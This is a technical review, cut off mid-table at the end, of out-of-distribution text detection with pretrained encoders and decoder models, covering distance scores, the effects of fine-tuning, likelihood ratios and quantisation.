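Uppaal and colleagues' title calls pretrained language models "near perfect" for out-of-domain detection. Of their eight pairs that combine two different datasets, seven use 20 Newsgroups as the in-domain data, and the texts in these pairs differ in more than subject. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) list average lengths for most of the datasets in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*. Newsgroup posts average 289 tokens, while CLINC150's out-of-scope queries average 9, Multi30K's captions 13, SST-2's sentences 19, HuffPost's news items about 30 and RTE's sentence pairs 48. Word count alone would probably separate many of these texts from newsgroup posts.

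IMDB's reviews average 230 tokens and are the only OOD texts on this list similar in length to the newsgroup posts. They are also the only ones that the model sometimes accepted as in-domain before fine-tuning. Its FPR95 on them was still only 1.2%, so differences in length can't fully explain why it detects OOD texts so well. But newsgroup posts often contain e-mail addresses, signatures and quoted replies, which film reviews lack, and a detector could rely on these instead of the subject. Comparing posts and reviews of equal length, with such formatting removed, would show how much the content contributes.

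Changing the in-domain data gives a more direct test. Chen and colleagues used RoBERTa Base without fine-tuning, with either 20 Newsgroups or SST-2 as in-domain data. The OOD texts were largely the same: questions from TREC, image captions, translated sentences, and sentence pairs from RTE and SNLI. A detector using Mahalanobis distance accepted 0.01% of them as in-domain with 20 Newsgroups and 35.8% with SST-2. SST-2 sentences are about as long as most of the OOD texts. The two datasets differ in more than length, but the near-perfect results clearly depend on the choice of in-domain data.

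Background shift isn't always easy to detect before fine-tuning either. Chen and colleagues trained toxicity classifiers on tweets and on Wikipedia comments, and used each dataset as OOD data for the other. Before fine-tuning, the model wrongly accepted 44.4% of the comments when tweets were the in-domain data, and 73.7% of the tweets when comments were the in-domain data. Detection was poor even though the datasets differ in both source and average length (17 tokens for tweets and 68 for comments).

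The choice of model also matters. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa Base accepted an average of 29.9% of OOD texts as in-domain on the study's four background shifts, compared with 58.7% for RoBERTa Large and 60.6% for BERT Base. Chen and colleagues suggest that BERT suffers from its less varied pretraining data, but that can't explain why RoBERTa Large did so much worse than RoBERTa Base.

A detector with a near-perfect AUROC can still have practical problems. With IMDB as the in-domain data and SST-2 as the OOD data, the model before fine-tuning had an AUROC of 0.996 with Mahalanobis distance, but the area under the precision-recall curve for OOD texts was 0.860. This area falls when there are many false alarms for each OOD text caught, and the test had far more IMDB reviews than SST-2 sentences, of which there were 1,821. With nearest-neighbour distance, the area was only 0.582, and the FPR95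 was 21.0%.

Most of Uppaal and colleagues' results also come from a single training run. To show stability, they report averages over three runs for two of the pairs, but these averages all match the single-run figures to three decimal places, so they may not be an independent check. Chen and colleagues' experiments, which average five runs, are better evidence for the general pattern. On IMDB and SST-2, they found an FPR95 of 1.5% before fine-tuning and 47.8% after.

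### What fine-tuning removes

Chen and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning discards general information about a text that the classification task doesn't need. They saved copies of RoBERTa at several points while fine-tuning it on SST-2, and trained simple classifiers to predict from each copy's sentence vectors how long the sentence was and whether two neighbouring words in it had been swapped.

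Accuracy on film sentiment rose during fine-tuning, while accuracy on both properties fell. The AUROC for detecting IMDB's reviews also fell, which makes sense because length is the most obvious difference between the two sets of film reviews. Mahalanobis distance accepted 0.01% of the IMDB reviews before fine-tuning and 91.3% afterwards.

A correlation doesn't show that the lost information caused the errors, so Chen and colleagues also tried three ways of preserving that information. The first was an optimiser designed to reduce forgetting. The second was a learning rate ten times higher for the head, so that the head does more of the adapting. The third was to train the head alone before training the whole network, so that full fine-tuning starts with a working head and should change the other layers less.

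| FPR95, average | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| Optimiser against forgetting | 78.4% | 33.1% |
| Higher learning rate for the head | 76.2% | 31.6% |
| Head first, then everything | 60.3% | 41.6% |

All three methods reduced the errors on background shift, which supports the explanation, but none came close to the model without fine-tuning. Training the head first reduced these errors most, but it was also the only method that made semantic shift harder to detect, perhaps because it left too much of the single-cluster arrangement in place.

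Using a different vector from the untouched model can also improve detection of one kind of shift while worsening detection of the other. When Chen and colleagues replaced the opening token's vector with an average over all tokens in the first and last layers, the untouched model's FPR95 fell from 70.7% to 47.5% on semantic shift but rose from 29.9% to 36.0% on background shift. Uppaal and colleagues had found almost no difference between the opening token and a token average, but they tested this only on 20 Newsgroups against other datasets, where there was hardly any room for improvement.

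### Using both models

Since each version of the model detects what the other misses, Chen and colleagues' own detector, GNOME, uses both. It computes the Mahalanobis distance $M_{\text{pre}}$ in the untouched model and $M_{\text{ft}}$ in the fine-tuned one. The two distances can be on different scales, so it subtracts the in-domain average $m$ from each and divides by the in-domain standard deviation $s$:

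$$d_{\text{GNOME}}(x)=\frac12\left(\frac{M_{\text{pre}}(x)-m_{\text{pre}}}{s_{\text{pre}}}+\frac{M_{\text{ft}}(x)-m_{\text{ft}}}{s_{\text{ft}}}\right)$$

Suppose in-domain texts have an average distance of 800 in the model before fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of 100, and 750 after fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of 50. A text from another source has distances of 1,100 and 760, which are 3.0 and 0.2 standard deviations above average, so its score is their mean, 1.6. A text from an unknown class has distances of 810 and 900, which are 0.1 and 3.0 standard deviations above average, so its score is 1.55. Both scores are well above the in-domain average of 0, although each text has a near-average distance in one of the models.

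The table compares FPR95 on the study's eight pairs. The first four are background shifts, and the other four are semantic shifts that use held-out classes or out-of-scope queries as OOD data. AG News is another collection of news articles.

| In-domain → OOD | Untouched | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, margin loss | GNOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDB | 0.01% | 91.3% | 32.6% | 0.04% |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 1.5% | 47.8% | 4.7% | 8.2% |
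| Tweets → Wikipedia comments | 44.4% | 88.5% | 72.5% | 53.4% |
| Wikipedia comments → tweets | 73.7% | 96.3% | 96.9% | 85.9% |
| HuffPost news | 90.1% | 58.2% | 59.3% | 64.8% |
| AG News | 87.6% | 64.1% | 67.5% | 63.3% |
| ROSTD | 31.3% | 1.1% | 11.1% | 1.5% |
| CLINC150 | 73.3% | 12.3% | 12.4% | 14.9% |
| Average | 50.3% | 57.4% | 44.6% | 36.5% |

GNOME is rarely the best detector for a given pair, but it usually performs nearly as well as the better of the two models it combines. This makes it useful when nobody knows what kind of unfamiliar text to expect. It still makes too many errors on toxicity and news for most uses.

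The margin loss is the best option with a single model. It largely preserved the distinction between IMDB and SST-2, whereas the supervised contrastive loss raised the FPR95 on IMDB → SST-2 to 63.1%. Both losses pull examples of the same class together, so it isn't clear why their results differ so much.

GNOME leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged because it doesn't alter the fine-tuned model, but it requires a second pass through a network of the same size. Combining models is not enough by itself, since averaging the distances from five separately fine-tuned models gave an FPR95 of 55.4%, hardly better than one model's 57.4%.

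### Recent work with frozen models

Some recent systems avoid the problem by never fine-tuning the encoder on labels. *DROID* (2025) detects out-of-scope intents with two sentence encoders that stay frozen during supervised training. One is based on BERT and was first trained to reconstruct corrupted sentences from unlabelled in-domain text. This resembles linear probing, but the encoders are trained to represent whole sentences, which should make the classes easier to separate than in plain RoBERTa.

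In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested whether newer models make fine-tuning unnecessary. They averaged a frozen model's token vectors and computed the marginal Mahalanobis distance without labels. They used the same two benchmarks as Xu and colleagues, whose best adapted BERT is included for comparison.

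| AUROC | CLINC150 | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, twelve distances, no adaptation | 0.767 | 0.933 |
| BERT, twelve distances, adapted | 0.821 | 0.981 |
| BERT, one distance, frozen | 0.791 | 0.965 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, one distance, frozen | 0.856 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3-4B, one distance, frozen | 0.903 | 0.951 |

With BERT, a single distance did better than Xu and colleagues' combination of twelve. The extra layers may have contributed little to their method, although the two studies also estimate the covariance differently.

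On CLINC150, the larger of these two Qwen3 models, which are text generators from Alibaba, clearly beat even the adapted BERT. It still scored well below the 0.984 that a RoBERTa model reached after fine-tuning with intent labels, so labels remain useful for detecting near-OOD texts. On film reviews, where the OOD texts come from other datasets, both Qwen3 models did slightly worse than frozen BERT.

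Barkley and colleagues also tried a more flexible detector, ReSCOPED. It trains a small diffusion model on the frozen vectors to estimate $s(z)$, the direction and steepness in which the density of in-domain vectors rises around a point $z$. The detector then compares the squared steepness with the curvature:

$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{-\operatorname{Tr}(\nabla_z s(z))}$$

For a standard Gaussian in $D$ dimensions, $s(z) = -z$ and the denominator is $D$, so $T(z) = \lVert z\rVert^2/D$. This is close to 1 for typical points, because their squared length is close to $D$. Vectors from real texts have a different typical value of $T$, and the detector flags texts whose $T$ is unusual for in-domain data.

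With BERT, ReSCOPED scored higher than Mahalanobis distance on CLINC150 (0.815 against 0.791) but much lower on film reviews (0.802 against 0.965). With Qwen3-4B, the two detectors scored within 0.003 of each other on both datasets. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as models improve. Two benchmarks are weak evidence for this conclusion in language, but the paper's image experiments show a similar trend.

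A frozen text generator can also keep generating text while a detector uses its vectors. ReSCOPED adds about 5.4 milliseconds per request with Qwen3-4B, and can reject a request before the model starts to write an answer. If a company wants to fine-tune such a model, training it to generate text may be safer than training a classification head. Yang and colleagues report in their survey of foundation models that generative fine-tuning generalises better because it matches the pretraining objective.

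## Detection with LLaMA and other decoder models

Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the scores developed for BERT to four sizes of LLaMA, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, distances between hidden vectors detected texts from other datasets almost perfectly at every size, but only the largest model did well at detecting unfamiliar requests from a familiar domain. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares the probability the model gives a text before and after fine-tuning, without using hidden vectors.

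### Scores for a model without a classifier

LLaMA has no classification head, so Liu and colleagues had it write the name of the class. They put each sentence under an input heading in a template, and the model writes the class name under an output heading. MSP and the energy score need one logit per class, but a class name can be several tokens long. In their example, "positive" splits into "posi" and "tive". They used only the first token of each name, and renamed a class if its name began with the same token as another's.

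Before fine-tuning, this gives a poor confidence score. Suppose the model assigns most of the probability after the second heading to a comment on the film, and only 0.02 to "posi" and 0.01 to "negative". The MSP is then 0.02, which depends more on how likely the model is to output a label at all than on whether the text is a film review.

The distance scores use the last token's vector. Besides Mahalanobis distance, Liu and colleagues tried cosine distance, which compares the direction of a text's vector $h(x)$ with the directions of the in-domain vectors $h_i$ and keeps the closest match:

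$$d_{\cos}(x) = 1 - \max_i \frac{h(x)\cdot h_i}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h_i\rVert}$$

The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so their cosine distance is 0. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, so their cosine distance is 1. The score does not depend on the vectors' lengths and needs no covariance matrix.

### Four sizes of LLaMA

The table shows AUROC without fine-tuning. For SST-2 and 20 Newsgroups, the OOD texts come from six or seven other datasets. For banking and travel, which are CLINC150 domains, half of each domain's intents are withheld from the detector, and the OOD texts are requests with those intents.

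| In-domain data | Score | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Mahalanobis | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| | Cosine | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| | MSP | 0.905 | 0.939 | 0.881 | 0.776 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Mahalanobis | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| | Cosine | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| | MSP | 0.441 | 0.622 | 0.533 | 0.616 |
| Banking | Mahalanobis | 0.896 | 0.905 | 0.895 | 0.951 |
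| | Cosine | 0.891 | 0.903 | 0.910 | 0.956 |
| | MSP | 0.720 | 0.739 | 0.733 | 0.823 |
| Travel | Mahalanobis | 0.895 | 0.942 | 0.926 | 0.959 |
| | Cosine | 0.887 | 0.922 | 0.928 | 0.976 |
| | MSP | 0.584 | 0.639 | 0.650 | 0.739 |

The distances detect far-OOD texts about equally well at every model size. The 20 Newsgroups result adds little, since RoBERTa was already nearly perfect there and the long posts are easy to distinguish from most other texts. SST-2 is a harder test. With cosine distance and no fine-tuning, RoBERTa Large accepted 41.4% of the OOD texts at the 95% threshold, and LLaMA-7B accepted 0.6%.

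Liu and colleagues conclude that near-OOD detection improves with size, but the improvement isn't steady. On banking, Mahalanobis distance did no better at 30B than at 7B, but gained almost six points at 65B. With cosine distance, the share of unfamiliar requests accepted as in-domain fell from 58.7% at 7B to 20.0% at 65B on banking, and from 73.8% to 7.6% on travel. These gains are large, but they come from one model and two domains of 15 intents each.

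### Teaching the model to write the label

Fine-tuning improves near-OOD detection without requiring a larger model. Liu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B generatively, meaning that it learned to produce the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_L$ of the class name after reading the sentence $s$. Training maximises

$$p(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(a_i \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

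$$W' = W + BA$$

In LLaMA-7B, each of the four adapted attention matrices $W$ is 4,096 × 4,096. With a rank of 16, $B$ is 4,096 × 16 and $A$ is 16 × 4,096, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers per matrix instead of about 16.8 million.

Fine-tuning LLaMA raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on banking from 0.896 to 0.958, slightly above the 65B model without fine-tuning. MSP rose from 0.720 to 0.936 on banking and from 0.441 to 0.959 on 20 Newsgroups, because the fine-tuned model has learned to predict a class name. Fine-tuned RoBERTa Large reached only 0.821 on banking with Mahalanobis distance. It tended to accept questions such as "what are my bills this month" as requests for an account balance. LLaMA usually got these right but still made mistakes when a question about bills contained the word "balance".

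To test whether the form of training matters, Liu and colleagues also replaced LLaMA's output layer with a classification head and trained the model on SST-2 in the usual discriminative way. All the detectors did worse than with generative training, especially the distance-based ones. The class clusters that formed during generative training stayed well apart from the OOD texts.

The comparison covers only one in-domain dataset with far-OOD inputs, so it doesn't show that generative training is also better for near-OOD detection. Generative training also doesn't prevent overfitting entirely. When training continued for a long time, detection from the logits got worse in some far-OOD tests.

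### One example per class

The bank may want a detector before it has collected many messages. Liu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with one, five and ten examples per class, and fitted the detectors on the same number of examples.

| AUROC, LLaMA-7B | 1 example | 5 examples | 10 examples | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, Mahalanobis | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.967 | 0.993 |
| SST-2, cosine | 0.954 | 0.973 | 0.991 | 0.993 |
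| Banking, Mahalanobis | 0.500 | 0.863 | 0.937 | 0.958 |
| Banking, cosine | 0.905 | 0.962 | 0.968 | 0.964 |

An AUROC of exactly 0.5 is expected from the formula. With one example per class, each example is its own class centre, so its deviation from the centre is zero. The shared covariance matrix and its pseudoinverse are then also zero, so every text gets a distance of zero and all the comparisons are ties.

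Talur and colleagues used shrinkage to repair the distance with five examples per class, but it can't help here if the deviations are measured from class centres, because it adds a multiple of the average variance, which is also zero. A detector could instead use deviations from the overall mean, or use Euclidean distance. Cosine distance also avoids the problem because it needs only a vector to compare with.

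Little of this success comes from the fine-tuning. With one example per class, the SST-2 classifier was 53.5% accurate, barely better than guessing, while cosine distance reached 0.954, so the pretrained vectors already separate film reviews from other texts. But the one-example banking detector still accepted 51.0% of the unfamiliar requests at the 95% threshold.

### Do the vectors point the same way?

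Liu and colleagues attribute the success of cosine distance to how LLaMA's vectors are spread out. They measured anisotropy, the average cosine similarity between all pairs of different texts:

$$\text{anisotropy} = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\left|\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}\right|$$

On CLINC150, anisotropy (the average cosine similarity between vectors) was 0.999 for RoBERTa Large and 0.47 for LLaMA-7B. These values correspond to angles of about 2.5° and 62°, so RoBERTa's vectors all lie in a narrow cone. LLaMA's vectors are more spread out, but Liu and colleagues go too far in calling them isotropic, because vectors with no preferred direction would have an average similarity close to 0.

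A narrow cone makes all cosine distances small, but this alone doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the distances. They rank texts wrongly if in-domain texts vary a lot in directions unrelated to familiarity. Suppose the in-domain vectors are centred on (100, 0, 0), with a standard deviation of 5 along the second axis and 0.5 along the third. The large first value shared by all the texts produces the narrow cone.

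| Text | Vector | Cosine similarity to the centre | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | (100, 5, 0) | 0.9988 | 1 |
| OOD | (100, 0, 2) | 0.9998 | 16 |

Cosine distance ranks the OOD text as more familiar than the in-domain text. Mahalanobis distance subtracts the mean, which removes the shared value of 100, and then divides each deviation by the standard deviation in its direction. This puts the OOD text four standard deviations from the mean and the in-domain text one.

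This fits some of the results. With SST-2 as in-domain data and no fine-tuning, RoBERTa Large had an AUROC of 0.971 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.919 with cosine distance, while LLaMA-7B's two scores were almost equal. But on 20 Newsgroups, RoBERTa Large scored 0.998 with both distances, so a narrow cone doesn't always make detection with cosine distance worse.

Anisotropy is an even weaker explanation for the banking errors. RoBERTa was 14 points behind LLaMA there with Mahalanobis distance, which anisotropy should largely leave unaffected. Those results also come from a fine-tuned RoBERTa, and Uppaal and colleagues found that fine-tuning moves RoBERTa Base's class centres roughly 90° apart. LLaMA-7B is about twenty times larger than RoBERTa Large and was trained on far more text, and both are plausible reasons for its advantage.

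Rescaling the vectors before computing cosine distance would be a more direct test. Whitening does this by subtracting the mean and scaling the data so that every direction has a variance of 1. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) applies it to detectors of security flaws in code. If $z(x)$ is the whitened vector and $N_k(x)$ are its $k$ nearest in-domain neighbours, the score is

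$$d(x) = 1-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in N_k(x)}\cos\big(z(x), z_i\big)$$

If whitening brought RoBERTa's cosine distance up to LLaMA's level, the anisotropy explanation would be more convincing. Liu and colleagues did not try it.

Rescaling may still matter for newer decoders. Saghir averaged the token vectors in the last layer of Qwen3-0.6B and measured the cosine distance to ten in-domain neighbours. This gave an AUROC of 0.668 on CLINC150, whereas Barkley and colleagues reached 0.856 with the same model and Mahalanobis distance. The tests differ in other ways, since Saghir matched the texts by length and used at most 500 in-domain reference examples, but cosine distance doesn't look like a safe default for every decoder.

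### Storing the weights with fewer bits

Companies often quantise a model, which means storing its weights less precisely to save memory. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 28 gigabytes at 32 bits each and 7 gigabytes at 8 bits, but an 8-bit number can have only 256 values. Liu and colleagues measured how quantisation affects LLaMA-7B without fine-tuning, using SST-2 as in-domain data.

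| AUROC | Mahalanobis | Cosine | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.905 |
| 16 bits | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.893 |
| 8 bits | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.874 |

The loss is negligible at 16 bits, but both distances lose three or four points at 8 bits. Near-OOD detection could lose more, because the differences between the vectors are already smaller, but the experiment doesn't cover it. A company that quantises its model should at least choose the detector's threshold again afterwards.

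*LoRA-BAM* (2025) proposes a detector for models fine-tuned with LoRA, including quantised ones. The detector reads the output vector of the small matrix $A$, which has only as many numbers as the LoRA rank (e.g. 16), and draws boxes around the in-domain vectors. Two separate clusters can get a box each, whereas a single Mahalanobis ellipse around both would also cover the empty space between them. In tests with medical exam questions as in-domain data, the detector rejected more OOD inputs than the alternatives while accepting most paraphrased medical questions.

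### Comparing two likelihoods

A decoder also assigns a probability to the text itself. Zhang and colleagues compare this probability in the base model, before fine-tuning, with the one in a model fine-tuned on in-domain text. The logarithm of their ratio adds up the differences over all tokens:

$$d_{\text{LR}}(x) = \log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{ft}}(x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{p_{\text{ft}}(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}$$

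Fine-tuning raises the probability that the model assigns to in-domain text, so this text gets a low score. The method needs no class labels. Many companies already have both the base model and the fine-tuned one, and with LoRA they can get the base model back by switching off the added matrices.

The theoretical argument starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If the distributions of OOD and in-domain texts were both known, no score would catch more OOD texts at a given false-alarm rate than the ratio of a text's probabilities under the two distributions. Nobody knows the OOD distribution, so Zhang and colleagues use the base model as a stand-in for human language in general. Using the in-domain likelihood alone amounts to assuming that OOD inputs are equally likely to be any string of characters, and most such strings are gibberish.

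Raw likelihood fails badly when 20 Newsgroups is the in-domain data. These are the AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2:

| OOD texts | Raw likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Multi30K | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| RTE | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| IMDB | 0.755 | 1.000 |

In more than 99% of pairs of an SST-2 film sentence and a newsgroup post, the film sentence was scored as more familiar because it was shorter. Arora, Huang and He had encountered the same problem when they summed GPT-2's log probabilities without dividing by the number of tokens.

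Suppose a newsgroup post has 289 tokens and a film sentence has 19, which are the average lengths in these datasets. The token probabilities in the table are invented but plausible.

| | Newsgroup post | Film sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per token, base model | 1/15 | 1/50 |
| Probability per token, fine-tuned | 1/10 | 1/60 |
| Log likelihood, fine-tuned | −665 | −78 |
| Log likelihood ratio | −117 | 3.5 |

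The fine-tuned model predicts the post's words much better, but the film sentence has a far higher likelihood because it is shorter. Length lowers the likelihood equally under both models, so the ratio of the two likelihoods reflects only the change due to fine-tuning.

Length still affects the ratio. If fine-tuning had instead raised the film sentence's token probability from 1/50 to 1/40, the sentence would score −4.2, far above the post's −117. The detector would then flag it even though fine-tuning had made it more probable. The perfect result on short texts may therefore be partly due to their length. Length can't explain all of it, because the ratio also works on IMDB, whose reviews are nearly as long as the posts. Dividing the log likelihood by the number of tokens would be a fairer baseline than raw likelihood, but the experiments don't include it.

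### Where the ratio works less well

For near-OOD inputs, Zhang and colleagues used the same kinds of assistant requests as the earlier studies. To get a baseline for their own detector, Shaheen and Mendelson repeated the method in 2026 with Gemma 2, an open model from Google.

Their detector needs no fine-tuning. It passes each layer's activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks them down into about 16,000 features, few of which are active at once. It averages the features over the tokens and keeps the ten strongest in each layer. From in-domain texts, it estimates the probability $p_\ell(j \mid i)$ that feature $j$ is active in layer $\ell$ when feature $i$ is active in the layer before. The score is the average surprise over all these steps, where $P_\ell$ contains the 100 pairs that combine a feature from the layer before with one from layer $\ell$:

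$$d(x) = \frac{1}{100\,(L-1)}\sum_{\ell=2}^{L}\;\sum_{(i,j)\in P_\ell}\log\frac{1}{p_\ell(j\mid i)}$$

The table compares AUROCs. For AG News, each of the four subjects served as in-domain data in turn, and the figures are averages.

| In-domain data | Llama 2 7B, raw likelihood | Llama 2 7B, ratio | Gemma 2 2B, ratio | Gemma 2 9B, ratio | Gemma 2 2B, features | Gemma 2 9B, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
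| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.973 | 0.955 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.900 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.866 | 0.849 | 0.739 | 0.836 |
| AG News | – | – | 0.765 | 0.753 | 0.920 | 0.853 |

Larger models don't clearly improve the ratio. Gemma 2 9B did worse than the 2B version on three of the four datasets, and Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference between 7 and 13 billion parameters. On CLINC150, a RoBERTa trained with intent labels and scored by Mahalanobis distance reached 0.982 in their comparison, well above the ratio.

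The ratio did worst on AG News, perhaps because fine-tuning on business news also makes the general style of news reports more probable, which would raise the probability of a sports report too. The feature-based detector separated the subjects better, and some of its remaining errors are debatable. When business was the in-domain subject, the technology articles it accepted most readily were largely about company earnings, such as a report on the computer maker Gateway's quarterly loss.

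Spam was another exception. With ordinary text messages as in-domain data, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.960 for raw likelihood. Zhang and colleagues point to the deliberate misspellings in spam. If both models assign a misspelled word the same low probability, that probability cancels out of the ratio but still lowers the likelihood.

Saghir's results on the same collection of text messages suggest that length explains much of raw likelihood's success, though misspellings may play some role. Spam messages were on average 2.3 times as long as ordinary ones, which lowers their likelihood regardless of spelling. When Saghir compared messages of similar length, Qwen3-0.6B tended to assign spam a higher average log probability per token than ordinary messages, with an AUROC of 0.298.

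The likelihood ratio did much better than raw likelihood on the Enron e-mail collection, with an AUROC of 0.991 against 0.721. If a company already has OOD examples, in this case spam, it can fine-tune the base model on them and compare the likelihoods from the two fine-tuned models. This raised the AUROC on text messages to 1.000.

### Scoring the answer to a question

Questions to a chatbot are often too short for the ratio to work well. Zhang and colleagues therefore include the fine-tuned model's answer in the score. MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve mathematical problems, shows why this might help. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it calculated the percentage of states that have one.

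With a question $q$ and a generated answer $a$, there are four possible ratios:

$$S_q = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(q)}{p_{\text{ft}}(q)},\quad S_a = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(a)}{p_{\text{ft}}(a)},\quad S_{q,a} = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(q,a)}{p_{\text{ft}}(q,a)},\quad S_{a\mid q} = \frac{S_{q,a}}{S_q}$$

$S_a$ scores the answer on its own, and $S_{a\mid q}$ scores it as a continuation of the question. The tests used models specialised in mathematics, law and medicine, and the table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter versions. The OOD questions came from SQuAD and BoolQ, which cover general knowledge, and from PIQA, which covers everyday physical tasks.

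| Model's specialty → OOD questions | $S_q$ | $S_a$ | $S_{q,a}$ | $S_{a\mid q}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics → SQuAD | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.653 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics → BoolQ | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.636 | 0.751 |
| Law → SQuAD | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.205 | 0.392 |
| Law → PIQA | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.854 | 0.005 |
| Medicine → SQuAD | 0.902 | 0.794 | 0.897 | 0.576 |
| Medicine → BoolQ | 0.927 | 0.801 | 0.907 | 0.352 |

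In the table from Zhang and colleagues, the best AUROC comes from $S_{a\mid q}$ for mathematics, $S_a$ for law and $S_q$ for medicine, so their results don't support their claim that $S_a$ consistently performs best. Still, $S_a$ is the safest choice. Its lowest AUROC in any test was 0.496, just below chance, with a 13-billion-parameter version of MetaMath, while each of the others sometimes fell far below chance.

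The low values of $S_q$ for mathematics may arise because fine-tuning often trains a model only on the answers, which doesn't directly raise the probability of the questions. If it slightly lowers the probability of each token in a question instead, the reductions add up over a long word problem and make it look unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues do not test this explanation. The variant also can't avoid the computation of answering an OOD question, because the model has to write the answer before the detector can score it.

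### Newer models

Liu and colleagues also ran a few tests on two other decoders. After the models were fine-tuned on banking requests, cosine distance had an AUROC of 0.970 with Llama 2 7B, 0.964 with the first LLaMA and 0.932 with OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta. The models rank in the same order on general ability.

*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) tested versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral further trained to represent whole texts. It compared the last token's vector with the mean of the token vectors, and averaged the results of ten detectors for each. Neither was reliably better. One version of Llama 2 detected spam text messages with an AUROC of 0.914 using the last token's vector and 0.789 using the mean vector. For one class of Wikipedia texts, a version of Llama 3 scored 0.754 with the last token's vector and 0.948 with the mean vector. Simple detectors such as nearest-neighbour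 distance did as well as neural networks trained for the purpose.

None of these models could detect a change of sentiment. With positive IMDB reviews as in-domain data and negative ones as OOD inputs, the highest average AUROC was 0.565. Both groups discuss films in the same style, and a detector given only positive reviews has no information that sentiment is what separates in-domain from OOD inputs.

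Tests on newer generations cover only small models. Barkley and colleagues used Qwen3, and Saghir tested a layer-based score on Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and SmolLM2, all with at most 4 billion parameters. Saghir notes that the results don't extend to frontier systems. The largest model in any of these experiments is still the 65B version of the first LLaMA, so it is unclear whether a newer model of similar size would show a similar jump in near-OOD detection. Tests of distance scores or likelihood ratios on open models released after Qwen3 and Gemma 3 are hard to find.

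## Detection in summarisation and translation models

A summarisation or translation model writes a whole text instead of choosing a class, so a detector can't measure the distance to the nearest class centre. The model produces one vector for each token it reads and one for each token it writes. Either the input or the output can be unfamiliar, and the model can write a nonsensical summary even of an ordinary article.

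Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) studied summarisation and translation in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. A conditional language model generates its output for a given input one token at a time, so an early mistake can spoil the rest. One summariser trained on BBC news sometimes summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted".

### Distance to the domain, minus distance to everything

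Ren and colleagues used models with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. They averaged the encoder's last-layer vectors over the input tokens to get an input vector $z$, and averaged the decoder's last-layer vectors over the output tokens to get an output vector $w$. The simplest detector fits one Gaussian to the input vectors of the training data and another to the vectors of the reference outputs. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance from a new example's $z$ to the first Gaussian and from its $w$ to the second.

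This distance is large for any text that is unusual in some direction, whether or not the direction has anything to do with the domain. Relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by subtracting the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to general text:

$$d_{\text{rel}}(z) = (z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) - (z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

The background Gaussian comes from *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), which fitted it to the classifier's own training data, ignoring the labels. A summariser has no class labels, so Ren and colleagues fitted the background Gaussian to web pages from C4 instead.

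The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus half the squared distance. The difference between the two distances is therefore a likelihood ratio, as in the comparison of base and fine-tuned LLaMA, but computed from hidden vectors:

$$d_{\text{rel}}(z) = 2\log\frac{p_0(z)}{p_{\text{in}}(z)} + \log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}$$

Suppose the vectors have two dimensions and both Gaussians are centred on the origin. The first dimension has a variance of 1 in both, perhaps because it reflects article length, which varies as much on the BBC's site as on the web. The second has a variance of 1 for BBC articles and 16 for web pages.

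| Text | Vector | Distance to domain | Distance to background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
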